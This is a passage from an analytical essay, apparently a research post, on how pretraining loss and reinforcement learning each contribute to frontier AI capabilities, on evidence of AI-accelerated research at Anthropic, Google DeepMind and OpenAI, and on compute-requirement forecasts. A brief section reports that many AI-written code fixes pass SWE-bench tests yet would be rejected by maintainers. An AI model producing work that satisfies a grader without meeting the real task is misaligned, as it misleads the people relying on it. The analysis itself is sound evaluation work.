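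These comparisons are compatible with Pachocki's claim that other methods mostly harness what pretraining supplies. A base model might contain a skill that it almost never uses, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, and RL could add 22 points by making the model use it reliably. But in that case, harnessing accounts for more of the measured progress from GPT-4o to o3 than pretraining does. Under a limit on loss, the two models would have counted as practically identical.

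### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but argues that it is a poor basis for a limit when used alone. Anthropic measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the two companies' curves can be compared, not their levels.

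His main objection is that loss doesn't capture the gains from RL. According to oaoage, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update (informally Claude 3.6 Sonnet) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. The gain from the October update to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, was about as large on the public ECI. Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores both jumped at roughly constant loss when the companies introduced reasoning, though by 7 points at Anthropic and 15.5 at OpenAI.

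Techkoll paraphrases Kaplan as saying that large-scale RL brought big capability gains with almost no change in loss. The lack of change is true almost by definition, because developers measure loss on the base model, before RL begins. overfeed.news lists a related point from Pachocki, that reasoning step by step does not reduce a model's perplexity. Kaplan's figures also show how large the capability gains were among models with indistinguishable pretraining loss.

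He has two other objections. A developer can change its loss by altering the training mix or the format of the test, without a matching change in what the model can do. In Ivanov's extreme case, a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite perplexity on any text containing one, however capable it is otherwise. A limit on loss would also push developers towards RL, which Kaplan thinks could be the more dangerous route.

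The last three models on Anthropic's curve are unreleased and date from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, describes a large fall in loss for the November model and a clear jump in capability over Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. One would expect loss and capability to improve together like this if pretraining had again become a major source of progress.

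Anthropic's ECI scores have risen faster since late 2025, which nostalgebraist suggested was a delayed effect of large-scale RL for reasoning. If RL were the only cause, we would not expect Anthropic's loss to fall faster too. It seems to have done so in 2026, so better base models are probably part of the explanation. But the change in loss is less distinct than the change in scores and may have come later, so RL could still explain the start of the speed-up.

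### Progress at a fixed loss

The comparisons between pairs of models are striking, but a developer choosing examples could easily pick the most striking ones. Ivanov used every open-weight reasoning model with a known base model and an ECI score, except one that was too large to run. That left 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov converted their losses to a form that doesn't depend on the tokenizer and fitted the equation

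ECI = a + b · (base-model loss) + c · (release date).

The coefficient c, which measures how much scores rise each year among models with equally good base models, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The open-weight frontier as a whole rose by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). The equation explained 90% of the variation in scores, and the result hardly changed when Ivanov switched between code, web pages and miscellaneous text.

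OpenAI's gain of 10.6 points between o1 and GPT-5.2, at nearly constant loss, is somewhat above that range. This isn't surprising, because OpenAI was scaling up RL very quickly that year and its pretraining had stalled. Choosing a year in which one input hardly changed also tends to make the other inputs look more important than they are over a longer period.

If the model and its assumptions hold, the 52% is an upper estimate of what RL compute itself contributed. Later models also had better RL methods, more varied environments, longer answers and, in many cases, training text generated by stronger models. Any of these could raise a score without lowering the base model's loss. The other 48% isn't due to pretraining alone, because a better base model also makes the same RL run more productive.

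### Why the capability indices stayed on trend

OpenAI's loss began falling much faster in early 2026, but neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index that Kinniment and colleagues use broke from its trend. This is hard to explain if loss and capability are closely linked. GPT-4.5 scored about 10 ECI points higher than GPT-4o, with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, the old decline of 0.022 a year would correspond to about 8 points a year, close to the 6 points a year by which non-reasoning models improved. The recent decline of 0.156 a year would correspond to about 56 points a year, four times the 14 that the ECI frontier has gained.

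Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich offered a possible explanation in a METR research note on 5 December, which Techkoll describes. They think models differ both in how well their base models predict text and in how effectively they use additional output tokens. Using tokens better can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly moves, because both indices let models write long answers. OpenAI's models have combined the two abilities in different proportions over time. METR reviews such notes less than its research reports.

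The trend could stay straight even if the loss curve bent sharply. As a hypothetical example, suppose OpenAI gained 1 point from lower loss and 13 from better use of tokens in 2025, then 8 from lower loss and 6 from better use of tokens in 2026. The total gain would be 14 points in both years.

This requires that progress in using tokens slowed at about the time pretraining sped up, which would be quite a coincidence without a common cause. RL may be that cause. Once RL compute approaches the scale of pretraining, a developer can no longer multiply it tenfold at little extra cost, and has more reason to put new chips into a larger base model. If that happened around the start of 2026, it would also help explain why the benchmark trend did not slow when cheap RL scaling was due to end. But Anthropic's models set many of the recent records, so changes at OpenAI could explain only part of the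 industry's steady trend.

Researchers could test the hypothesis by giving every model the same low limit on output tokens and scoring them again. If the hypothesis is correct, the gains from 2024 and 2025 should shrink, and OpenAI's scores should rise faster after February 2026. If the scores still followed one straight line, the relationship between loss and capability would have to differ from what METR suggests.

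Alternatively, equal falls in loss may not produce equal gains in ECI points. Most of the indices' benchmarks may have been too close to their maximum scores to show the advantage of a better base model. OpenAI's new results in mathematics came from a model at 0.76, and a test with known answers can't include research problems of that kind. In that case, the indices have missed some of the effect of better pretraining and might also miss some of its effect on research work.

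### Most 2026 Claude models used less than 1e26 FLOP

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, wrote on 4 December that people usually overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each used less than 1e26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), McCandlish then confirmed that the total includes RL and other post-training.

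"Most" allows important exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training compute on LessWrong, notes in a reply to backslashN that the statement is consistent with the larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Claude Opus 5.5, having exceeded the limit. He thinks the models under the limit include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5. The Claude models with the highest scores in the second half of 2026 could therefore all be exceptions. Nesov uses 3e26 FLOP as a possible figure for the first Fable 5 model, but this is a guess.

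The limit is still surprisingly low for the models it does cover. It is about 30 times the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024. Nesov had previously guessed that the Opus 4 models used 3e26 FLOP in pretraining alone. Part of the difference may come from the assumed arithmetic precision. Chips can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, or more on some newer designs, so an estimate based on chip time gives a higher FLOP total if it assumes 8-bit arithmetic. Nesov now thinks that Anthropic probably used 16-bit arithmetic and a smaller model.

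The limit may also leave out compute that helped produce these models, since 机器之心 presents it as applying to a single training run. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, some of Opus 4.8's ability came from a run that its own total doesn't include. DeepSeek's use of more than 40 teacher models makes this a realistic concern.

Because the figure includes RL, it gives a loose upper bound on the RL compute of each model it covers. Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 models is about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per active parameter. Pretraining would then use about 7.3e25 FLOP by the standard formula. At most 2.7e25 FLOP would remain for everything else, enough for about 250 million RL rollouts of 30,000 tokens. RL could therefore have used anywhere from a trivial amount of compute to 37% as much as pretraining.

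With a smaller base model, RL could have taken half of the total or more, as it did for Cursor's Composer models.

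## Tests of research work and reports from inside the laboratories

Capability indices and loss curves cover far more than research, so they only indirectly show whether a model can do a research engineer's job. In tests of the job itself, models now outperform skilled people on some engineering tasks that a program can score, but they are still poor at deciding what is worth doing when nobody can check the answer quickly. It is also unclear how much models have sped up research. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, while Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up.

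### Reproducing a paper and speeding up a training script

CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of the company's use of Claude up to May 2026, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and close to 100% of the time fifteen months later. The benchmark therefore can no longer show whether newer models are better. In August, Anthropic said that its own most concrete task-based evaluations had also begun to saturate, and Benzinga (2026) reports that the company became less confident in its estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research.

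Another of Anthropic's tests leaves more room for scores to rise. With each new release, the company gives Claude some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude rewrites part of the code, times it, checks that it still passes a fixed set of correctness tests, and tries again. It might merge several operations so that the chip reads memory less often, or use less precise arithmetic where the tests allow it. The score is the original running time divided by the final one.

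Claude Opus 4 sped up training code by about 3 times on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview sped it up by about 52 times in April 2026. With the newer model's code, a training run that originally took an hour would take about 69 seconds. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speed-up.

Anthropic calls this superhuman. That seems right for a working day, although the human figure is how long a person takes to reach a modest target, not the best a person could do in a month. The gap also looks bigger than it is because speed-ups multiply. A factor of 4 is two doublings, and a factor of 52 is just under six.

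This test would make an almost ideal RL environment because a program computes the score within minutes and small improvements earn partial credit. If RL improves any research-engineering skill, it should improve this one. But Mythos Preview also belongs to a class of larger models than Opus 4, so the rise from 3 to 52 reflects a change of base model as well as any extra RL.

### METR's long tasks

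In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. METR's original data, for 2019 to 2025, had shown a doubling about every seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year. Models did somewhat worse on the more expensive tasks in the new suite. This would be expected if much of the skill came from practice in RL, because tasks that are expensive to test on are usually expensive to train on too. But the expensive tasks may also be harder in ways that human working time doesn't capture.

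The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. When METR enlarged its suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all wrong by as much as one tester typically differs from another. No test has yet checked whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the measured growth.

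Increasing a model's time horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

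This weakens one piece of evidence for RL, the jump in Anthropic's best horizon when it introduced reasoning. By the figures Anthropic cites, that horizon grew more than 20-fold in a year, from about 4 minutes with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to an hour and a half with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model. It grew only 8-fold in the following year, reaching 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6. Because the earlier jump crossed nearly all of the flat stretch, it exaggerates what Anthropic gained by introducing reasoning, and the later growth may have been the greater achievement.

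### Whether passing the test means doing the job

METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that maintainers of the software projects in SWE-bench Verified would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that pass the tests. RL with the same kind of tests would do little to correct this, because the rejected fixes would earn full reward.

Anthropic's records of its own staff's coding sessions are more encouraging. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. Claude went through the running jobs, changed one environment setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, reproduced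 the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

This is a clear example of research engineering. The 76% figure warrants more caution, because another Claude model judges whether each session succeeded and engineers choose which problems to give Claude.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion from data on real work at OpenAI and Google. Naam converts ECI scores into METR-style horizons and gets 26.7 hours for the best model of September 2026, at an 80% success rate. Naam's figures for internal work are about 12 minutes at OpenAI (133 times shorter) and about 9 minutes at Google (177 times shorter).

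Much of this gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam compares each company's internal figure with the estimate for the same model, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. These are still large, but Naam's critics have objected that some real requests are impossible to satisfy. Suppose that 15% of requests are impossible or too vague to satisfy. A model then has to succeed on 94% of the remaining requests to reach 80% overall. With METR's curve and an illustrative slope of β = 0.8, that alone shortens the horizon almost sixfold, which would reduce a ratio of 33 to about 6. If 20% of requests were impossible, even a perfect model would succeed on at most 80%.

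So the internal horizons probably understate what models can do, and METR's horizons overstate how well they do on ordinary work. At the current doubling rate, a sixfold gap would take about nine months to close if performance on real work improves as fast as performance on the benchmark. Naam argues that it doesn't, and that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts.

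### Judgment when feedback is slow

Kinniment and colleagues also included research tasks that depend on judgment, and models did worse where feedback was slow or unclear. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems for METR's researchers to score. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Work on either task is hard to check quickly. For example, someone usually has to build an evaluation and run it on several models to find out whether it measures anything interesting.

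The failure may be partly due to a lack of context. A good evaluation for METR depends on what METR has already tried and which questions keep coming up in its work, so a clever outsider might also propose ideas its staff had rejected a year earlier.

Models do better at smaller decisions. Anthropic collected 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers took a wrong turn while working with Claude on an open-ended problem. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

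Anthropic acknowledges that winning half of these comparisons doesn't amount to matching human judgment, because it deliberately picked moments when the human had chosen badly. The trend is more useful than the level, but it is not very precise. With 129 cases, a simple 95% interval on the 13-point improvement runs from about 1 to 25 points. The judge may also rate suggestions higher when they resemble its own.

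A quick, reliable score can make judgment less important. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves.

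But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Agents that get a score after each experiment can try many bad ideas, at about $22 an hour, but someone with one month and one large training run can't.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously, but expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. The evidence from METR and Anthropic mostly supports their claim about the chasm. AI's judgment seems to be improving, but the gap can still widen if judgment improves more slowly than the skills that programs can grade. Some open-ended tasks, though, have results that are easy to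 check. The task of fixing Anthropic's crashing training jobs had no specification, but the engineer could tell at once when the crashes stopped. AI's weakness is clearest in tasks where even the finished answer is hard to check.

### What this implies about the two stages

Large-scale RL should make models strong wherever a grader exists. Developers can turn tests like these into coding environments, and they have built hundreds of thousands of such environments. There is no obvious reason for pretraining to favour gradable work so strongly, since its text includes plenty of essays, reviews and arguments as well as code. The models' strength on gradable work is therefore reasonable evidence that RL supplied much of their reliability in research engineering. It is weaker evidence about where the underlying skills came from, because RL needs a base model that sometimes succeeds.

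The weakness in judgment is harder to interpret. Developers may lack tasks for training judgment. If checking one research decision takes an experiment of 100 GPU-hours, a small RL run with 10,000 rollouts would need a million GPU-hours for grading alone, ten times what DeepSeek used for R1's entire first RL phase. If a lack of tasks is the cause, the base model may have a good deal of judgment that training has not brought out.

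Alternatively, base models may not have much research judgment. Papers mostly describe what worked, and seldom record the other ideas researchers considered or why they dropped a project early. A model could learn from papers to write a convincing research proposal without learning which proposals succeed. Anthropic considers it unclear whether current training methods and architectures could produce this kind of judgment.

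Three experiments would help to tell the explanations apart, and none needs a new frontier model.

- METR or a developer could collect many more evaluation designs from one model. If staff had read 30 and found none useful, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. A few good designs among several hundred would mean that the model can produce them but can't pick them out, which RL might fix. None among thousands would suggest a limit in the base model.
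- Researchers could give the judgment tests to OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, whose pretraining losses were almost the same. Better judgment over that period would have to come from later training, better data or longer reasoning. If scores stayed flat and then rose with the lower losses of 2026, the base model was probably holding them back.
- A developer could train on its own past decisions. It has records of thousands of finished experiments that a model hasn't seen, so it could ask which of two changes worked better and score the answer immediately. If RL on these records improved decisions in an unfamiliar research area, the main problem would be a shortage of tasks. Repeating the training on base models with different losses, as Cursor did for coding, would show how much the starting point matters.

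The third experiment is the most convincing but the easiest to misread. A model could improve its score by learning patterns specific to one company, such as which team's ideas usually work, without learning anything about research.

Anthropic's next-step results slightly favour a shortage of tasks as the explanation, because judgment improved within five months on decisions whose consequences appear in the same session. But the best score came from Mythos Preview, which has a larger base model, so the size of the base model could also explain the results.

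### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If models are becoming good research engineers, research should speed up. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

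METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, and the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and the rate would have reached 1.2 without it. If the true rate is 1.3, AI added only 0.24. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025.

The estimate depends heavily on Anthropic's version of the ECI, and different ways of analysing those scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR suggests that the estimate is lower when it includes other developers' models either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

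Evidence from staff is weaker still. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would with no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes a fourfold gain in output from a fourfold speedup in everything employees do, including thinking and meetings, and describes such a speedup as very unlikely. Someone who does half of their work four times as fast and the other half at the old speed finishes only 1.6 times as much. METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier Anthropic survey, and cited its own research on how badly calibrated such answers tend to be.

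The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa argues in a METR note that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies that coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Even if so, the pace of research may not have doubled, because faster engineers still have to wait for chips.

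Anthropic's statements have been close to METR's estimate. In a document published in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and said it was plausible that the company had already passed that level. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

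Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than extra compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has crossed this threshold as well. That reading is defensible, but the range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to confirm it.

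### Google DeepMind's different answer

By contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

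The 88% is compatible with AI writing most of the code. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share across Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75%, with human developers reviewing the result. Anthropic's share was a little over 80% in May. The two companies have similar shares of AI-written code but reached opposite conclusions about their research, which suggests that the share is a poor guide to research speed.

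The conclusions may conflict less than they seem. A 1.3-fold acceleration, the low end of METR's range, would be hard to see in a capability index over a single year, and Google DeepMind could have one without calling it significant. Its engineers mostly use Google's own models, although some have permission to use Claude Code. Its leaders may not all agree with the report. In an interview covered by The News International in November, one of them, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

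In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but people still set the priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with these increases in activity.

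None of these accounts separates the effect of pretraining from that of RL, though METR has seen data that might. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR says the material Anthropic gave it included metrics on pretraining and RL, and training compute in each domain. According to METR, Anthropic said its extensive redactions removed information that could help other developers. Publishing everything might not settle the question, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

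## What the split implies for compute requirement estimates

Forecasters often estimate the compute requirement as a single figure and compare it with the compute developers are likely to have each year. If pretraining and RL serve different functions, a developer could have enough FLOP in total and still fail because too little of it went into one stage.

### An estimate built on pretraining loss

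Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, derives a compute requirement from pretraining loss alone. It assumes that AI could transform science once its papers were very hard to tell from a human scientist's. The better a model predicts human text, the more of its output a judge has to read to spot it. Epoch AI's central guesses are that a human judge would need about 21,000 tokens, and that people need 53 times as many tokens as a perfect judge, who would therefore need about 400. If ten-to-one odds convince the judge, the model's loss has to be within ln(10)/400, or about 0.006, of the lowest possible loss. The scaling law Epoch AI used, which predicts loss from model size and data, then gives roughly 1e34 FLOP.

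This simplified calculation is sensitive to its inputs. Requiring ten times as many tokens multiplies the compute by about 3 million. Epoch AI also treated the result as a soft upper bound, because someone might find a more efficient way to produce good reasoning than imitating people. It therefore moved its estimates towards 1e25 FLOP, which would lower an estimate of 1e34 FLOP to about 2e31.

RL with verifiable rewards is one of these more efficient methods. A grader that runs a training script doesn't check whether the code looks human. The Direct Approach puts GPT-4o and o3 almost equally far from automating research, although they are 22 points apart on Anthropic's capability index. Epoch AI adjusted its estimate downward to allow for some discoveries of this kind, but it had to guess their size.

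### If only total FLOP counts

The simplest fix is to add RL compute to pretraining compute and keep a single requirement. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses a requirement of this form: an illustrative 1e28 FLOP to train AI that can automate AI research.

A single total works reasonably well if developers divide their compute sensibly. Suppose a model's score is

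3 log P + log R + constant,

where P is pretraining compute and R is RL compute, so a tenfold increase in pretraining is worth three times as much as a tenfold increase in RL. The best split gives RL 25% of the total, which is within the range that Shen and colleagues found for small chess models. A developer who gives RL only 1% needs 1.8 times as much total compute for the same score, and one who gives it 0.01% needs 5.7 times as much.

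On these assumptions, moving from a poor split to a good one reduces the compute requirement a few-fold, and a developer can make this gain only once. Total compute would have been a misleading measure in 2024, when RL's share was tiny, but it should become more reliable as developers approach a sensible split. However, the formula sets no limit on how far RL can make up for weak pretraining, and the experiments on base models give reasons to doubt that RL can do so indefinitely.

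### If the base model sets a ceiling

In the sigmoid law that Khatri and colleagues fitted to their RL runs, the pass rate rises from R₀ towards a ceiling A. Rearranging the law gives the RL compute C needed to reach a target pass rate R*:

C / C_mid = ((R* − R₀) / (A − R*))^(1/B).

Suppose a model starts with a pass rate of 0.2 on a research-engineering test and needs 0.7 to be useful. If its ceiling is 0.6, no RL budget is large enough to get it there. If a larger base model raises the ceiling to 0.75, the required RL compute depends on B, the steepness of the curve. The developer needs ten times C_mid, the compute that delivers half of the eventual gain, when B = 1, and 3.4 times C_mid when B = 1.9.

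The compute requirement now consists of an amount of pretraining and the amount of RL that goes with it. The table below shows how the two trade off under invented assumptions. The ceiling is 0.6 at 1e26 FLOP of pretraining, and each tenfold increase in pretraining cuts the gap between the ceiling and a perfect score by 37%. The starting pass rate stays at 0.2, B is 1, and C_mid is a tenth of the pretraining compute.

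| Pretraining FLOP | Ceiling | RL FLOP needed to reach 0.7 | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4e26 | 0.697 | no amount is enough | – |
| 5e26 | 0.710 | 2.5e27 | 3.0e27 |
| 7.5e26 | 0.733 | 1.1e27 | 1.9e27 |
| 1e27 | 0.748 | 1.1e27 | 2.0e27 |
| 2e27 | 0.780 | 1.2e27 | 3.2e27 |

A developer who pretrains with 4e26 FLOP will fail no matter how much RL it does. With 25% more pretraining compute it can succeed, but only by using a lot of compute in total. The route with the lowest total uses more compute for RL than for pretraining. The total changes fairly little near that point, and the middle two routes differ by less than 10%.

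The largest practical problem is estimating the ceiling. If it is 0.71 instead of 0.75, the RL requirement in the earlier example rises from 10 to 50 times C_mid. Cheng and colleagues fitted one coding run in two ways and got ceilings of 48.5% and 38.0%, so a target of 45% would be reachable on the first fit and impossible on the second. Khatri and colleagues found that ceilings also move when developers fix problems in their training methods, so the ceiling A does not depend on the base model alone.

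Leading base models may have already passed the necessary level of pretraining. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, find it plausible that post-training alone could take existing base models to a superhuman AI researcher "relatively efficiently". This is a judgment, and they give no calculation to support it. If they are right, only the RL compute requirement still matters, and a limit on pretraining loss would do little to delay automation. The evidence that existing base models are sufficient is stronger for engineering than for research judgment.

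The pair of numbers also affects who could meet the requirement. A company that downloads a strong open-weight model has to pay only for RL, as Cursor largely did with Kimi K2.5. backslashN worries that agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters may already be too late, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below 1e26 FLOP. If there is a ceiling, how serious that worry is would depend on how good the freely available base models are.

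### If environments are the scarce input

FLOP may be a poor measure of RL if environments matter far more than rollouts. Based on the exponents that He and colleagues found for software agents, halving the part of the loss that training can remove takes about 6 times as many environments, or about 1,000 times as many rollouts in the existing ones. Adding environments, each with the same number of rollouts, would take about 6 times the FLOP, while adding rollouts to the existing environments would take about 1,000 times. A forecast that uses RL FLOP without counting environments could therefore be wrong by a factor of more than 100, although these exponents come from an 8-billion-parameter model and small training runs.

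The requirement would then be expressed as a number of good tasks. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters learns from the first 100 rollouts in each environment and gains nothing after that. At 30,000 tokens per rollout, each environment can make use of 2.4e18 FLOP. A developer who wants to use 5e25 FLOP on RL needs about 21 million environments, far more than the roughly 800,000 in the largest published collections. At $20 each, the price in the OpenSWE project, 21 million environments would cost about $420 million.

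The largest developers could afford to pay for 21 million problems. Epoch AI says OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs, including RL environments. It would be harder to find that many distinct problems of suitable difficulty and check that the graders work. If longer rollouts let each environment absorb ten times as much compute, developers would need only 2.1 million.

The supply of environments could also improve suddenly if AI agents learned to write reliable graders for new kinds of work. Epoch AI raises the possibility that AI could accelerate its own progress just by building better RL environments. In that case, the date of automation would depend less on the growth of computing clusters than most forecasts assume.

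### How RL gains become algorithmic progress

Compute requirements fall over time as methods and data improve, and forecasters use past models to estimate how fast. If they count only pretraining FLOP, they credit any gain from RL to algorithmic progress.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give a rate of about sixfold a year. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, using the method behind the ECI. They then modelled capability as

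capability = k · ln(training FLOP) + b,

where k is the return on compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, which shared a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

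The rate is very uncertain, with a full range from no progress to fiftyfold. The original Llama family alone gives a fivefold rate, Llama 2 gives fourfold and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. All three families predate large-scale RL for reasoning, so k measures the return on pretraining. Ho and colleagues treat reasoning models as a notable algorithmic improvement, which is reasonable under their definition but puts RL's contribution into b. Epoch AI's database of notable models lists fine-tuning compute separately from total training compute.

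GPT-4o and o1, which may share a base model, show how large the effect can be. Ho and colleagues give them capability scores of 1.77 and 2.28. If both models used the same pretraining compute, that gap corresponds under Ho and colleagues' formula to a 21-fold gain in efficiency within seven months, equal to about 20 months of progress at the sixfold annual rate. Some of this gain came from o1's longer answers, and training FLOP also excludes the compute used to generate them.

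If o1's RL used 10% as much compute as pretraining, counting it lowers the efficiency gain from 21-fold to 19-fold, so the gain was mostly real. Projecting that gain forward is misleading, because developers can't repeatedly introduce reasoning to models that lack it. If pretraining compute then stays fixed while RL grows from 10% of it to ten times it, total training compute rises tenfold, but a count of pretraining FLOP misses the increase.

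Leaving out the compute used to train a teacher model causes a similar error. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. This is an efficiency gain of more than 30-fold if only DistilBERT is counted, but training both models took slightly more compute than training BERT alone. Distillation therefore saves compute for developers who already have the teacher, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to reach a capability for the first time.

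A requirement estimate depends heavily on the choice of rate. The table starts with an assumed requirement of 1e29 FLOP and a developer whose largest run uses 1e26 FLOP, a figure that grows fourfold a year.

| Yearly fall in the requirement | Requirement after two years | Years until the developer reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1e29 | 5.0 |
| 3-fold | 1.1e28 | 2.8 |
| 6-fold | 2.8e27 | 2.2 |
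| 10-fold | 1e27 | 1.9 |
| 50-fold | 4e25 | 1.3 |

A compute requirement that falls threefold a year is, after two years, four times as high as one that falls sixfold a year. The arrival dates differ by only about seven months, because the developer's compute is also growing.

Better accounting could raise or lower the rate. Removing the one-off gain from introducing RL would lower it, while including continuing improvements in RL methods and environments would raise it. Epoch AI, which describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy", gives a best guess of about tenfold a year for all training compute, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

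A single rate of algorithmic progress can't describe improvements in RL training if each method has a ceiling on its pass rate. Suppose a better method raises the ceiling from 0.6 to 0.75. No amount of extra RL compute would have reached 0.7 with the old method on the same base model, so the efficiency gain at that pass rate is infinite, while at 0.5 it may be modest. A forecaster interested in research engineering therefore needs the rate at the level of skill that automation requires.

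### What current forecasting models do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a single term for training compute. In their model, time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of algorithms A, and algorithms improve at a rate that depends on experimental compute E:

Y = F(AC), dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ.

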